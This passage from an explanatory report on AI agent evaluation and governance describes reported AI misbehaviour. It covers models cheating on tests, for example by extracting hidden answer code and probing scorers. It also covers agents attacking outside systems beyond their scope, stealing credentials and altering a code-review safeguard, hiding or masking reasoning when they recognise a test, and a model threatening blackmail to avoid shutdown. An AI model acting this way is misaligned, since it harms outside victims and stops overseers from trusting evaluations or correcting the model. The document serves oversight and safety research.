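Two testers can also run the same model in the same harness and disagree about the score. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. Sol often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated in the same harness.

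| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards those runs) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable if the question is whether the agent can do the job, but it probably understates ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. Counting it as success treats finding a loophole as equivalent to doing the work. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI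 and on the long-term trend when it concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models.

Other models besides Sol have cheated in evaluations. The Decoder reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in an AISI study cheated on cybersecurity tasks, in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs. AISI has people read the transcripts of its published capability evaluations so that cheating doesn't inflate the scores. A release criterion should state the scoring rule alongside the limit. METR's highest estimate is about 24 times its lowest, depending on the rule, so a manager who chose the rule after seeing the results could also determine the outcome. When an evaluation tests whether an agent respects limits, the rate of cheating is itself a finding, and there is no reason to remove it from the data.

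### AISI's study of unrequested attacks

In July 2026, AI agents in several cybersecurity tests reached real systems outside the tests. AISI then examined whether Astra would do something similar by attempting a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, against targets outside its assignment. AISI published the results on 28 September.

In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers gave a pre-release version of the model a security challenge. Other language models simulated everything it interacted with, so no action reached a real system. The challenge was hard, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. AISI switched off the cyber classifiers, programs that detect and block this kind of activity, to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened.

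Astra completed an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, Sol in 6.3 percent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed an attack when AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. OpenAI's system card, first published more than three weeks earlier, gives different figures from AISI's testing: 60 of 499 samples (12 percent) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. The overall rate therefore seems to depend heavily on the version of the test, but in the system card's figures, clearer wording cut it by a factor of thirty.

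Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models ever did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Many companies plan to control agents by having them ask before risky steps. In this study Astra could ask, but no person answered its requests.

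OpenAI's own test for a similar fault had ranked the models in the opposite order. The company took very difficult hacking exercises and added a second, easier target in surrounding infrastructure that the model was not authorised to access. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of cases and Astra in none. On its launch page, OpenAI gave the rates as 48 and 0 percent and cited them as evidence that Astra was its most aligned model. In the system card, it was more cautious and warned that a zero rate of attacks on two planted services was limited evidence about other tasks. AISI's result supports that warning. OpenAI penalises unauthorised actions in training, and Astra may have learned to leave test infrastructure alone without learning to apply the same restraint to the open internet.

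The 29.2 percent is how often Astra went ahead with the attack in AISI's simulation once it was in a position to do so. It does not estimate how often the released product attacks anyone, which also depends on how often a task puts the agent in a similar position and how often the safeguards miss the attack. Suppose, with invented figures for the rest, that one task in 10,000 creates the opportunity and the safeguards miss one attack in 100. The product would then complete about one attack in 3.4 million tasks, or one every five weeks at 100,000 tasks a day. The calculation works only if the miss rate was measured on attacks of the same kind, because a model skilled enough to carry one out may also be good at avoiding detection. AISI concluded that Astra could possibly attempt such an attack outside a simulation, and that sandboxing and monitoring may be needed in addition to OpenAI's standard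 safeguards.

### What a clean record can rule out

An attack rate of 29 percent shows up in a few dozen runs. The failures that worry a company with a popular product are much rarer, and a test may well contain none of them. The formula from the invoice test applies here too. If runs are independent, the 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which *n* clean runs in a row would be a one-in-twenty stroke of luck:

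(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the agent's failure rate is about 1 percent. An agent that failed at that rate would have about a 5 percent chance of passing the test without a fault, and it would fail about 1,000 times a day if it carried out 100,000 tasks a day. The true failure rate may be far lower, but 300 runs are too few to show it.

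To bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000, a tester needs 3/0.00001 = 300,000 clean runs, and even then the agent could fail about once a day. That many runs is feasible for short tasks in a cheap simulator, but not for long tasks. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's December test cost $168, Help Net Security reports, so 300,000 runs would cost about $50 million.

OpenAI's largest behavioural test in the system card covered 54,218 coding tasks. A monitor graded Astra's actions from 0 to 4 and gave no run a 4, the grade for an action that is part of a broader misaligned plan. By the same formula, the upper bound is about 1 in 18,000, or five to six cases a day at 100,000 tasks. But this bound applies only to cases the monitor flags. If the monitor catches only a share *r* of the real cases, a run produces a flag with probability *rp*, and the bound on *p* becomes 3/(*rn*). The bound therefore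 doubles if the monitor misses half the cases.

The formula also assumes that each run is an independent random sample of the tasks the agent will face. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 10 scenarios, each repeated 30 times with small changes of wording. If the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, the repeats add no information. The company effectively has 10 observations, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26 percent. The effective number is usually between 10 and 300. Survey statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of repeats per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 30 repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 19 independent runs, and the bound is about 14 percent. New scenarios are therefore a better use of a testing budget than more repeats.

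Astra's system card includes a good example from Apollo Research, a British nonprofit that tests models for deception. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra produced no false data labels in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. The formula puts the failure rate below 0.015 percent. Without that explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 percent, more than ten times the bound. The 20,000 clean runs were good evidence only about a prompt that included the explanation.

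### When the model recognises the test

More runs do not help if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Apollo looked for signs of this in Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers or acts. At the second-highest reasoning effort, Astra expressed awareness of a test in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. At the highest effort, Astra's rate was 50.6 percent. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

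Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, testers will observe a rate of 1 percent. If it recognises all of them, they will observe zero, even if the model misbehaves far more often in real situations.

Tests can also overstate the danger, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do to real people. AISI regards this as the main limitation of its Astra study. Astra frequently considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the 29.2 percent figure would exaggerate the danger. AISI doubts that this is the whole explanation, because in earlier incidents models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real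 environment as simulated and then went out of scope. An agent that goes out of scope because it believes its environment is simulated is dangerous whenever that belief is wrong.

Testers can count only the cases in which a model says it recognizes a test, and with Astra this count has become less reliable. OpenAI measured how well models follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning. For passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases, Sol in 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 in 1.7 percent. When OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the trivia question it had been asked, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. That question was easy, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a hard task requires. But noticing a test may not require much reasoning, so the percentages for expressed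 awareness are best read as minimums.

### The dispute over contrived tests

In July 2025, a group at AISI published a critique of research that used similar tests to study scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that a model's developers do not share. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the group objected that many studies relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and drew exaggerated conclusions. It compared them with the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which excited scientists read too much into chimpanzees' signing.

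The best-known target of criticism was an Anthropic experiment from May 2025. Researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most news coverage left out how hard the researchers had worked to get this result. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, explained that when a model found a harmless alternative, they changed the scenario to rule it out, and continued until the harmful option looked best. For example, when a model wrote to the chief executive, they added a line saying that the executive was on a plane.

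Lynch defended the method as a deliberately shocking demonstration of the risks, and noted that the model could always have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger said the team had been open that this was a stress test, not normal use. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, felt that the critique was too broad and lumped his work in with weaker studies, although AISI had credited his 2024 paper on models that resist retraining with a strong control condition. Sören Mindermann, who co-wrote the blackmail study, agreed that the field needed better experimental design, but argued that models change so fast that researchers also need quick, less rigorous exploration.

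Both sides have a point. One case of blackmail proves that the behaviour is possible, which may be enough to justify a safeguard, but it cannot show whether an agent meets a limit of one failure in 1,000 tasks. For that, testers need the information that José Orallo, an AI researcher at Cambridge, asked for: how likely the behaviour is, which conditions make it more likely, and what mechanism produces it. The 2026 tests of Astra provide some of this information. AISI compared three models and changed the wording of the scope to see what difference it made, and Apollo ran a control condition twice the size of its main experiment. But their scenarios are still artificial, and neither test can establish how often an agent would meet such a situation at work.

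### Tests drawn from real work

OpenAI tried to get closer to ordinary use with the 54,218 coding tasks, which came from its own employees' past work with Codex, its coding agent. The company calls the method deployment simulation, and it has four steps:

1. Select past tasks that involved at least one tool call and for which the conversation and files can be restored.
2. Keep the conversation as it was up to the last turn, and have each model produce a new final turn in the same harness that employees use.
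3. Let another model stand in for the tools. It can run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace to make its responses realistic.
4. Have a monitor grade the new turn for misaligned behaviour.

Astra received 34 flags at level 3, and Sol received 73 on the same tasks. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, an employee asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it altered a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code into the live product. At Astra's rate of 0.063 percent, 100,000 tasks a day would lead to about 63 such actions. Astra did better than Sol overall but searched for credentials more often. After what happened at PocketOS, a company whose agents work near live passwords should give credential searches more weight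 than the total.

The replayed tasks were fairly convincing. When a judge model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of runs, far less than in Apollo's scenarios but more than the 0.76 percent in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer level-3 flags than Sol, which makes it less likely that Astra's advantage came from spotting the test.

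Replaying a single turn misses problems that develop through the model's own actions over a long session. The tasks also come from OpenAI's engineers, whose habits and permissions may differ from those of customers. OpenAI considers the results more useful for judging internal risk than for judging the public product. AISI instead sought realism by modelling its scenario on recent incidents. This lets testers check whether a new model repeats a known failure, but AISI acknowledged that finding failures no earlier model has shown remains unsolved.

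Tests drawn from real work are also harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can play the public games in ARC-AGI-3 and see what the benchmark requires. OpenAI can hardly publish its employees' code and conversations, so a reader who doubts that there were only 34 serious cases can examine the four published examples but not the other 54,000 tasks.

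## Governing internal use and test runs before release

OpenAI could test Astra on real coding tasks because its employees had already assigned such tasks to agents. By the time a company decides whether to sell a new model, staff may have used it for weeks on live code, and testers will have tried to draw out its most dangerous abilities. The agent can do harm in both settings before release.

### How an unreleased agent can do harm

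Employees may give an agent wider permissions than a customer would. At OpenAI, staff can connect internal models to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's safety policy. If an agent with this access leaks data, it is already inside most of the company's defences.

The agent also helps build its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. According to Freedom Bunker, METR estimated in November that perhaps 80 percent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress came from AI doing AI research. If such an agent takes a shortcut in the code that trains or tests the next model, the resulting fault may remain in a product that its developers believe they have tested properly.

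Tests are dangerous for a different reason. A hacking evaluation gives the model attack tools and a target, and pushes it hard to succeed, often with its safeguards turned off. If the test environment has a path to the internet, the model can reach someone's real system.

### The breaches of 2026

This happened to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July, when OpenAI agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion into its data-processing systems and disclosed it on 16 July. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

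After an investigation, METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

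Anthropic found similar cases when it reviewed 141,000 of its own evaluation runs. On 30 July, it announced that Claude models had hacked three organisations, which it declined to name. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches occurred in misconfigured evaluations going back to April, and that a malicious software package from the model Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic later disclosed in its share prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Freedom Bunker reports that one of them obtained administrator access and changed system settings.

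Two more developers had such cases. Meta said in August that a "misconfiguration" in tests by Irregular had given its Muse model internet access, and the model hacked another company. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May. KTVU reports that Google disclosed this on 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

AISI then measured how often models overstep in tests. In 122 runs in late July, it logged 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Freedom Bunker. The actions were uncommon but not isolated, occurring in 10 runs, or about 8 percent (the 95 percent interval is roughly 4 to 15 percent if the runs were independent).

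The 17 actions can't be used to judge Mythos 5 without knowing how many of the 122 runs used it. If 110 did, its share of the actions would be about what one would expect by chance, but if only 40 did, it would look much worse than the other models. The number of actions also overstates the evidence, because an agent that has gone out of scope once may do so several more times in the same run.

### Bad configuration or bad behaviour

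Developers disagree about whether these cases reveal a fault in the test environment's configuration or in the model's behaviour, and the answer affects what they should repair. A configuration fault would have exposed other models too. A behavioural fault should count against release, because it would persist wherever the model is used, including in a customer's systems.

Meta and Anthropic both described their incidents as configuration problems. Testers had told these models to hack, and a model that treats the systems around it as practice targets may attack any it can reach. On this view, no outsider would have been harmed if nobody had left a path to the internet.

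The explanation fits the Hugging Face breach less well. Those agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei treated this as misalignment and warned that a more capable swarm with the same fault could do far more damage. According to IT之家, OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. Its later advice on training also deals with behaviour, asking developers to stop rewarding agents for finishing tasks in risky or unintended ways during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

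The best evidence comes from AISI's simulation of supply-chain attacks, because it put several models in the same situation. Astra attacked far more often than Sol, and GPT-5.5 never attacked, a difference that configuration can't explain. But Astra attacked far less often when its instructions stated the scope more explicitly, so the set-up matters too. The model and its instructions determine how often an agent attempts an attack, but an attack can reach a real victim only if the network allows it.

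An incident report is incomplete if it gives misconfiguration as the only cause. The developer should close the path that let the model leave its assigned scope, run the same model through the repaired test, and publish how often it still attempts to leave.

Even that rate would need careful interpretation, because a test may overstate the danger. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about what a test is meant to measure. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the ranking of models is more trustworthy than the rates.

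### Checking a model before staff use it

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes. Containment protects less once employees start using the model, because the model then needs access to real systems. At that stage OpenAI relies more on alignment tests and live monitoring, paying particular attention to attempts to bypass security limits or send sensitive data to unauthorised destinations.

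These checks are mostly voluntary. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for a model at the Critical level, and OpenAI says the framework it wrote for regulators covers internal use "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight.

Anthropic assesses the risks before it begins a more powerful training run, and its Responsible Scaling Officer has to sign the assessment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" and limited its use while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. The passage does not identify the model or the length of the delay.

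The quotation comes from Amodei's essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards rules that he wants Congress to impose on every frontier developer. His proposal would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a frontier model or deploying it internally, and would let regulators block either step (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

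A company with a new agent could turn these ideas into a short procedure:

1. Keep the agent in a sandbox with copies of the code and saved web pages, and log every tool call.
2. Ask someone outside the development team to compare the results with limits written beforehand, and to list the systems that the agent may reach.
3. Give a small group of employees access to those systems only, with a monitor that can stop the agent.
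4. Add more employees after a set number of tasks without an out-of-scope action. If one occurs, return the agent to the sandbox.

If a company bars its staff from using a model, it loses evidence as well as productivity. Ordinary internal work is one of the few sources of realistic evidence about an agent, and without it the company would have to judge the model by artificial tests alone. Letting a small, closely monitored group use the model provides some of that evidence while limiting any damage.

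### Isolated tests and what they cost

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI rebuilt its internal research systems. IT之家 reports that environments for frontier training no longer connect to the live internet, and that several layers separate a model from the outside, including sandboxes with limited permissions, virtual machines and network boundaries. OpenAI also built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has forgotten to build an off switch.

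The switch takes only thirty-five seconds, but a person or an automated system has to trigger it. OpenAI did not establish until July 20 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. Monitoring matters so much because a week's delay in noticing an attack would make the speed of the switch irrelevant.

Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI told The Register that it would not pass the cost directly to customers.

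Isolation also makes tests less informative. An agent that will browse the web for customers must handle pages that change, logins that fail and strangers who plant instructions, and a sealed environment can only imitate these. OpenAI warns that newer models are better at spotting synthetic data and inconsistent responses from tools. They may therefore easily recognize a test environment as artificial even if earlier models did not.

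Testers have a few ways to compromise. They can give the agent a stored copy of the web, which has real pages but doesn't let the agent log in or buy anything. They can have other language models play the outside world, as AISI did, though the agent may notice the simulation. Or they can allow limited live access, with narrow permissions and a person on call.

For hacking tests, the developer should accept a less realistic test, because a mistake harms people who never agreed to take part. For an agent that books travel, live access with a low spending cap may be better, because the worst likely error is a ticket that the company has to refund. Giving the same agent live access to customers' passport details would be harder to justify.

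### OpenAI's pauses

After tracing the July breach to the agents, OpenAI moved to contain them. It then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning aimed at deploying its latest models, Axios reported on 18 August. Its largest planned frontier run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). In its August post, OpenAI cited both the breach and the evidence about Astra's cyber abilities that had led it to stop some Astra research.

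The next pause came after a research model got limited internet access during training on 20 September, despite its network isolation. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. According to the Press Trust of India, the pause the company announced also covered running those models with tools, so it affected internal work with agents too.

The September pause was an improvement on the two-week one because it was broader and began before anyone reported damage on the scale of the July breach. But the escape came only a month after OpenAI had promised to make its research environments more secure, so outsiders have reason to want such promises tested.

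Both pauses were responses to events. Unless a developer has written down which events stop which work, an outsider cannot judge whether a pause was too short or whether an earlier incident should also have led to one. A written rule might require the developer to stop all training with tools after any unauthorised internet connection, and list the tests the repaired environment must pass before work resumes.

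### Anthropic's delays and the 14-day wait

The restriction on internal use is one of several measures in Amodei's November essay, and press reports have sometimes run them together. Johnson, for example, applies the six-week delay to the public release of a model. The Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* keeps the measures separate:

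| Measure | What Anthropic delays | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later pretraining | The first stage of training for its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Limited internal use | Full access for staff to a frontier model | While Anthropic tested further and strengthened its controls |
| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to make later models more capable | 14 days after training |

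Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, which is a decision about customers.

Amodei said that no safety or security incident caused the pretraining delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve alignment, and it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Meanwhile, it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mathur reports that it moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run models, to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic therefore loses their work on the product as well as the six weeks.

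The 14-day wait deals with recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build more capable successors. If a company immediately uses a new model to build the next one, people have little time to study it. During the wait, once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use, it may use the model for security, alignment and safety work, but not for research intended to make later models more capable. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the period.

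Anthropic's release dates show roughly how much the length of the wait matters. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. Suppose that both advanced the frontier and that each finished training equally long before its release. A 14-day wait would have kept Opus 5.5 out of capability research for less than a third of those 48 days, while the 60-day legal minimum that Amodei proposes would have kept it out for all of them. Older models could have continued the research in either case, so the wait delays only the extra help from a new model.

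The exemption is harder to apply than the 14-day period. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter post, objects that Anthropic alone decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety research. Much work is both. For example, a better test environment may help researchers find dangerous behaviour, but it may also be used to train a stronger agent. Anthropic could reduce the ambiguity by classifying each project before the 14 days begin.

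### What an outsider could verify

Anyone can see that a company has not released a model. Most of the steps before release leave no such public trace.

| Step | What outsiders can see now | What would let them check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | An October prospectus and Amodei's essay | The original schedule and the actual start date |
| Limited internal use at Anthropic | Amodei's statement | Records of who had access, and when |
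| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The announced rule | Logs that show which model worked on which project |
| OpenAI's training pauses | The company's announcements and press reports | Records of computing use for those days |
| OpenAI's isolated training environments | A general description | Permission for an outside team to attack the sandbox |
| OpenAI's 35-second stop | The figure | An unannounced drill |

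The pretraining delay has the best support. Anthropic said in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month" to protect its weights. Tech Trenches doubts that anyone can audit the dates, but accepts that the schedule changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The filing predates the November start that Anthropic gave up, which weakens the suspicion that the company missed a deadline and came up with a safety reason afterwards, though it does not prove that safety was the only reason.

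Breaches are easier to check when the victim can speak publicly. Hugging Face found the July intrusion on its own, and METR examined what the agents had done. Outsiders cannot check the breaches in Anthropic's disclosure without knowing which three organisations were affected. In other cases, the target is known but the source of the attack is uncertain. The research lab Transluce found that agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website with tactics like those of OpenAI's agents, but it did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

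Evaluators working inside the companies could check several rows of the table. ITPro reports that OpenAI has promised its assessors access to model checkpoints (saved versions from training), source code and monitoring systems. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that the companies are giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. An evaluator could find most violations of the 14-day rule without those secrets, using a log of projects, models and dates.

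### A safety case before training continues

On 28 September, eight days after its model got past the network isolation, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is safe enough. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

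The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the guidelines ask for:

- Alignment. Developers clean the training data and penalise models that exploit their test environments. They also track how often a model recognises a test, with thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders do not see the model's reasoning, so that training does not teach it to evade monitors that read that reasoning.
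- Containment. Testers attack the sandbox with saved versions of the model in training, after a safety analysis, and also attack every service that the model could touch.
- Monitoring. A live system alerts a person on call and automatically pauses a run before it leads to harm. Developers store the agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter.

A safety case mainly adds a burden of proof on the people who want to continue, who have to make their argument before the next stage. During a pause, someone has to argue for stopping work that is already under way. The blocking thresholds could also meet the first condition for a checkable decision. For example, if a developer had set a limit of 20 percent on test recognition, a result like the 41.1 percent that Apollo found for Astra would have stopped the run or forced a written explanation. Permanent transcripts would help investigators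 afterwards, since neither an agent nor an employee could alter or delete the evidence.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment. They would have applied to the September escape, which happened in training. The Hugging Face breach happened in an evaluation, so a safety case for training would have helped only if training and the evaluation shared a sandbox or monitoring. The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta also came from tests. A developer that adopted the guidelines as written would still need an equivalent document for dangerous evaluations, and another for when its staff start using the model.

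IT之家 reports that by November OpenAI was introducing a safety-case process that requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and that the company accepted this would slow its releases. METR is due to assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If METR can read the safety case for that run and compare it with the transcripts, it will be able to tell whether the argument was sound, which no outsider can do if OpenAI keeps the case private.

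## Writing system cards, risk reports and safety cases

Having to write a safety case can make a developer's staff more careful, even if nobody else reads it. But customers, regulators and researchers can judge only the documents that the developer publishes or shows them. The four main kinds of document differ in subject, readership and when they must be ready.

| Document | Purpose | Main readers | When it has to exist |
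| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model card | Describe one model's intended uses and its test results by group and condition | People who want to build on the model | At release, by custom |
| System card | Report the tests, risks and safeguards of a model or product | Customers, researchers, journalists | At release, by custom, though some laws also require a report |
| Risk report | Argue how large a developer's risks are at a given time, across its models and internal uses | The company's leaders and board, outside reviewers | Every three to six months under Anthropic's policy |
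| Safety case | Argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting | Whoever has to approve that use | Before the use begins |

A system card and a risk report can't replace each other. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers the company's models only up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi thought this lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so a customer considering that model had to rely on its system card. But a system card need not mention a stronger model that the developer's staff already use internally.

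A safety case is narrower than a system card or a risk report because it covers one use in one setting. For example, a safety case for letting an agent read a code repository does not support letting it change the code.

### What an agent's record has to add

The two facts that mattered most in the PocketOS deletion were what the agent's token could do and whether anyone could undo a delete command. Even a flawless card for the underlying model would have left out both. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure buyers and regulators. An agent's record therefore needs eight more entries. The details below are invented for the agent that pays suppliers' invoices.

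| Entry | What the company might write |
| --- | --- |
| Harness version | Payment harness 3.2, in use since 4 May |
| Tools | Reads invoices, looks up purchase orders, creates payments |
| Permissions | Can pay approved suppliers up to €5,000 per invoice; cannot add a supplier or change a bank account |
| Points of human approval | A clerk approves payments above €2,000, except in the overnight run, which nobody supervises |
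| Test conditions | A copy of the payment system with the same permissions, and human approval switched off |
| Failed tests | On 20 April, harness 3.1 paid four invoices twice in a test of 3,000 |
| Known gaps | No tests on handwritten invoices or on suppliers outside the EU |
| Version history | Every change to the model, harness, tools or permissions, with the tests repeated after it |

Companies can easily describe human approval in a misleading way. In HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build their own agents, approval is on by default when a user sets up an agent. But according to Staufer and colleagues, agents that start automatically, for example when a database changes, can run without it. A record that mentioned only the default would be accurate but would mislead most readers. A record should state both the default setting and the most permissive one a customer can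 choose.

The record should include failed tests because a pass is weak evidence if the developer could have repeated the test until the agent passed. Customers can also use the failures to see which faults the developer has found and claims to have fixed, and decide what to test again.

Known gaps and version history are most useful when an earlier document turns out to be wrong. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its classifiers had had a gap for eleven months without the company noticing. It therefore retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report from a security perspective. A dated list of safeguards lets readers work out which earlier assurances and decisions relied on the faulty classifiers.

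### Agent cards and policy cards

The term "agent card" has two meanings. In the AI Agent Index, an agent card is a standard set of fields that outside researchers fill in about a product, so that people who choose or regulate agents can compare products. In the Agent-to-Agent protocol, a technical standard that six of the 30 indexed agents support, it is a file that describes what an agent can do and how to contact it, so that other programs can find it. This file contains little about safety.

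Proposed policy cards state, in a format that software can read, what an agent may do, what it must not do and what it has to log. For example, a rule might require a clerk to approve payments above €2,000. An agent card describes the rule as it stood when the card was written, so the description becomes false without anyone noticing if an engineer later raises the limit to €4,000. If the harness reads the limit from the policy card before each payment, the engineer has to edit the card to change the limit, and the file's history shows who changed it and when.

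This works only for rules that software can apply. A program can compare an amount with a limit, but it can't easily decide whether an email to a supplier is misleading. A policy card also contains no evidence about how the agent behaves within its permissions. An agent allowed to pay invoices of up to €5,000 may still pay the wrong ones. A company that runs agents therefore has reason to keep both the policy card and the longer record, and to use the card as the source for the record's permissions entry.

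A correctly formatted card also doesn't prove that the harness enforces the stated limits. To confirm that, an outsider would need to see the agent attempt a forbidden payment and the harness block it. This takes a few minutes in a test account, much less time than checking most claims about a model's tendencies.

### A sentence that a reader can check

Many safety documents contain a claim like "extensive testing found low risk". No later event could prove it false, because "extensive" and "low" are undefined. HubSpot's documentation is nearly as vague. Staufer and colleagues found a statement that Breeze had undergone penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break into a system, but they found no description of the method or results.

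Here is a checkable version for a coding agent, again with invented figures.

| Part | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The agent rarely changes files outside its assigned folder. The company's limit, set on 3 March before testing, was 5 such tasks in 2,000. |
| Measure | A script compares every file in the repository before and after each task. |
| Number of runs | 2,000 different tasks, drawn at random from last quarter's work. The agent changed an outside file in 4 of them. |
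| Interval | 0.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 0.05 to 0.5 percent. |
| Conditions | Model 4.1 in harness 2.3, write access to the whole repository, no internet access, no human approval. |
| Evidence withheld | The text of the tasks, because it contains customers' code. A named auditor has read it. |

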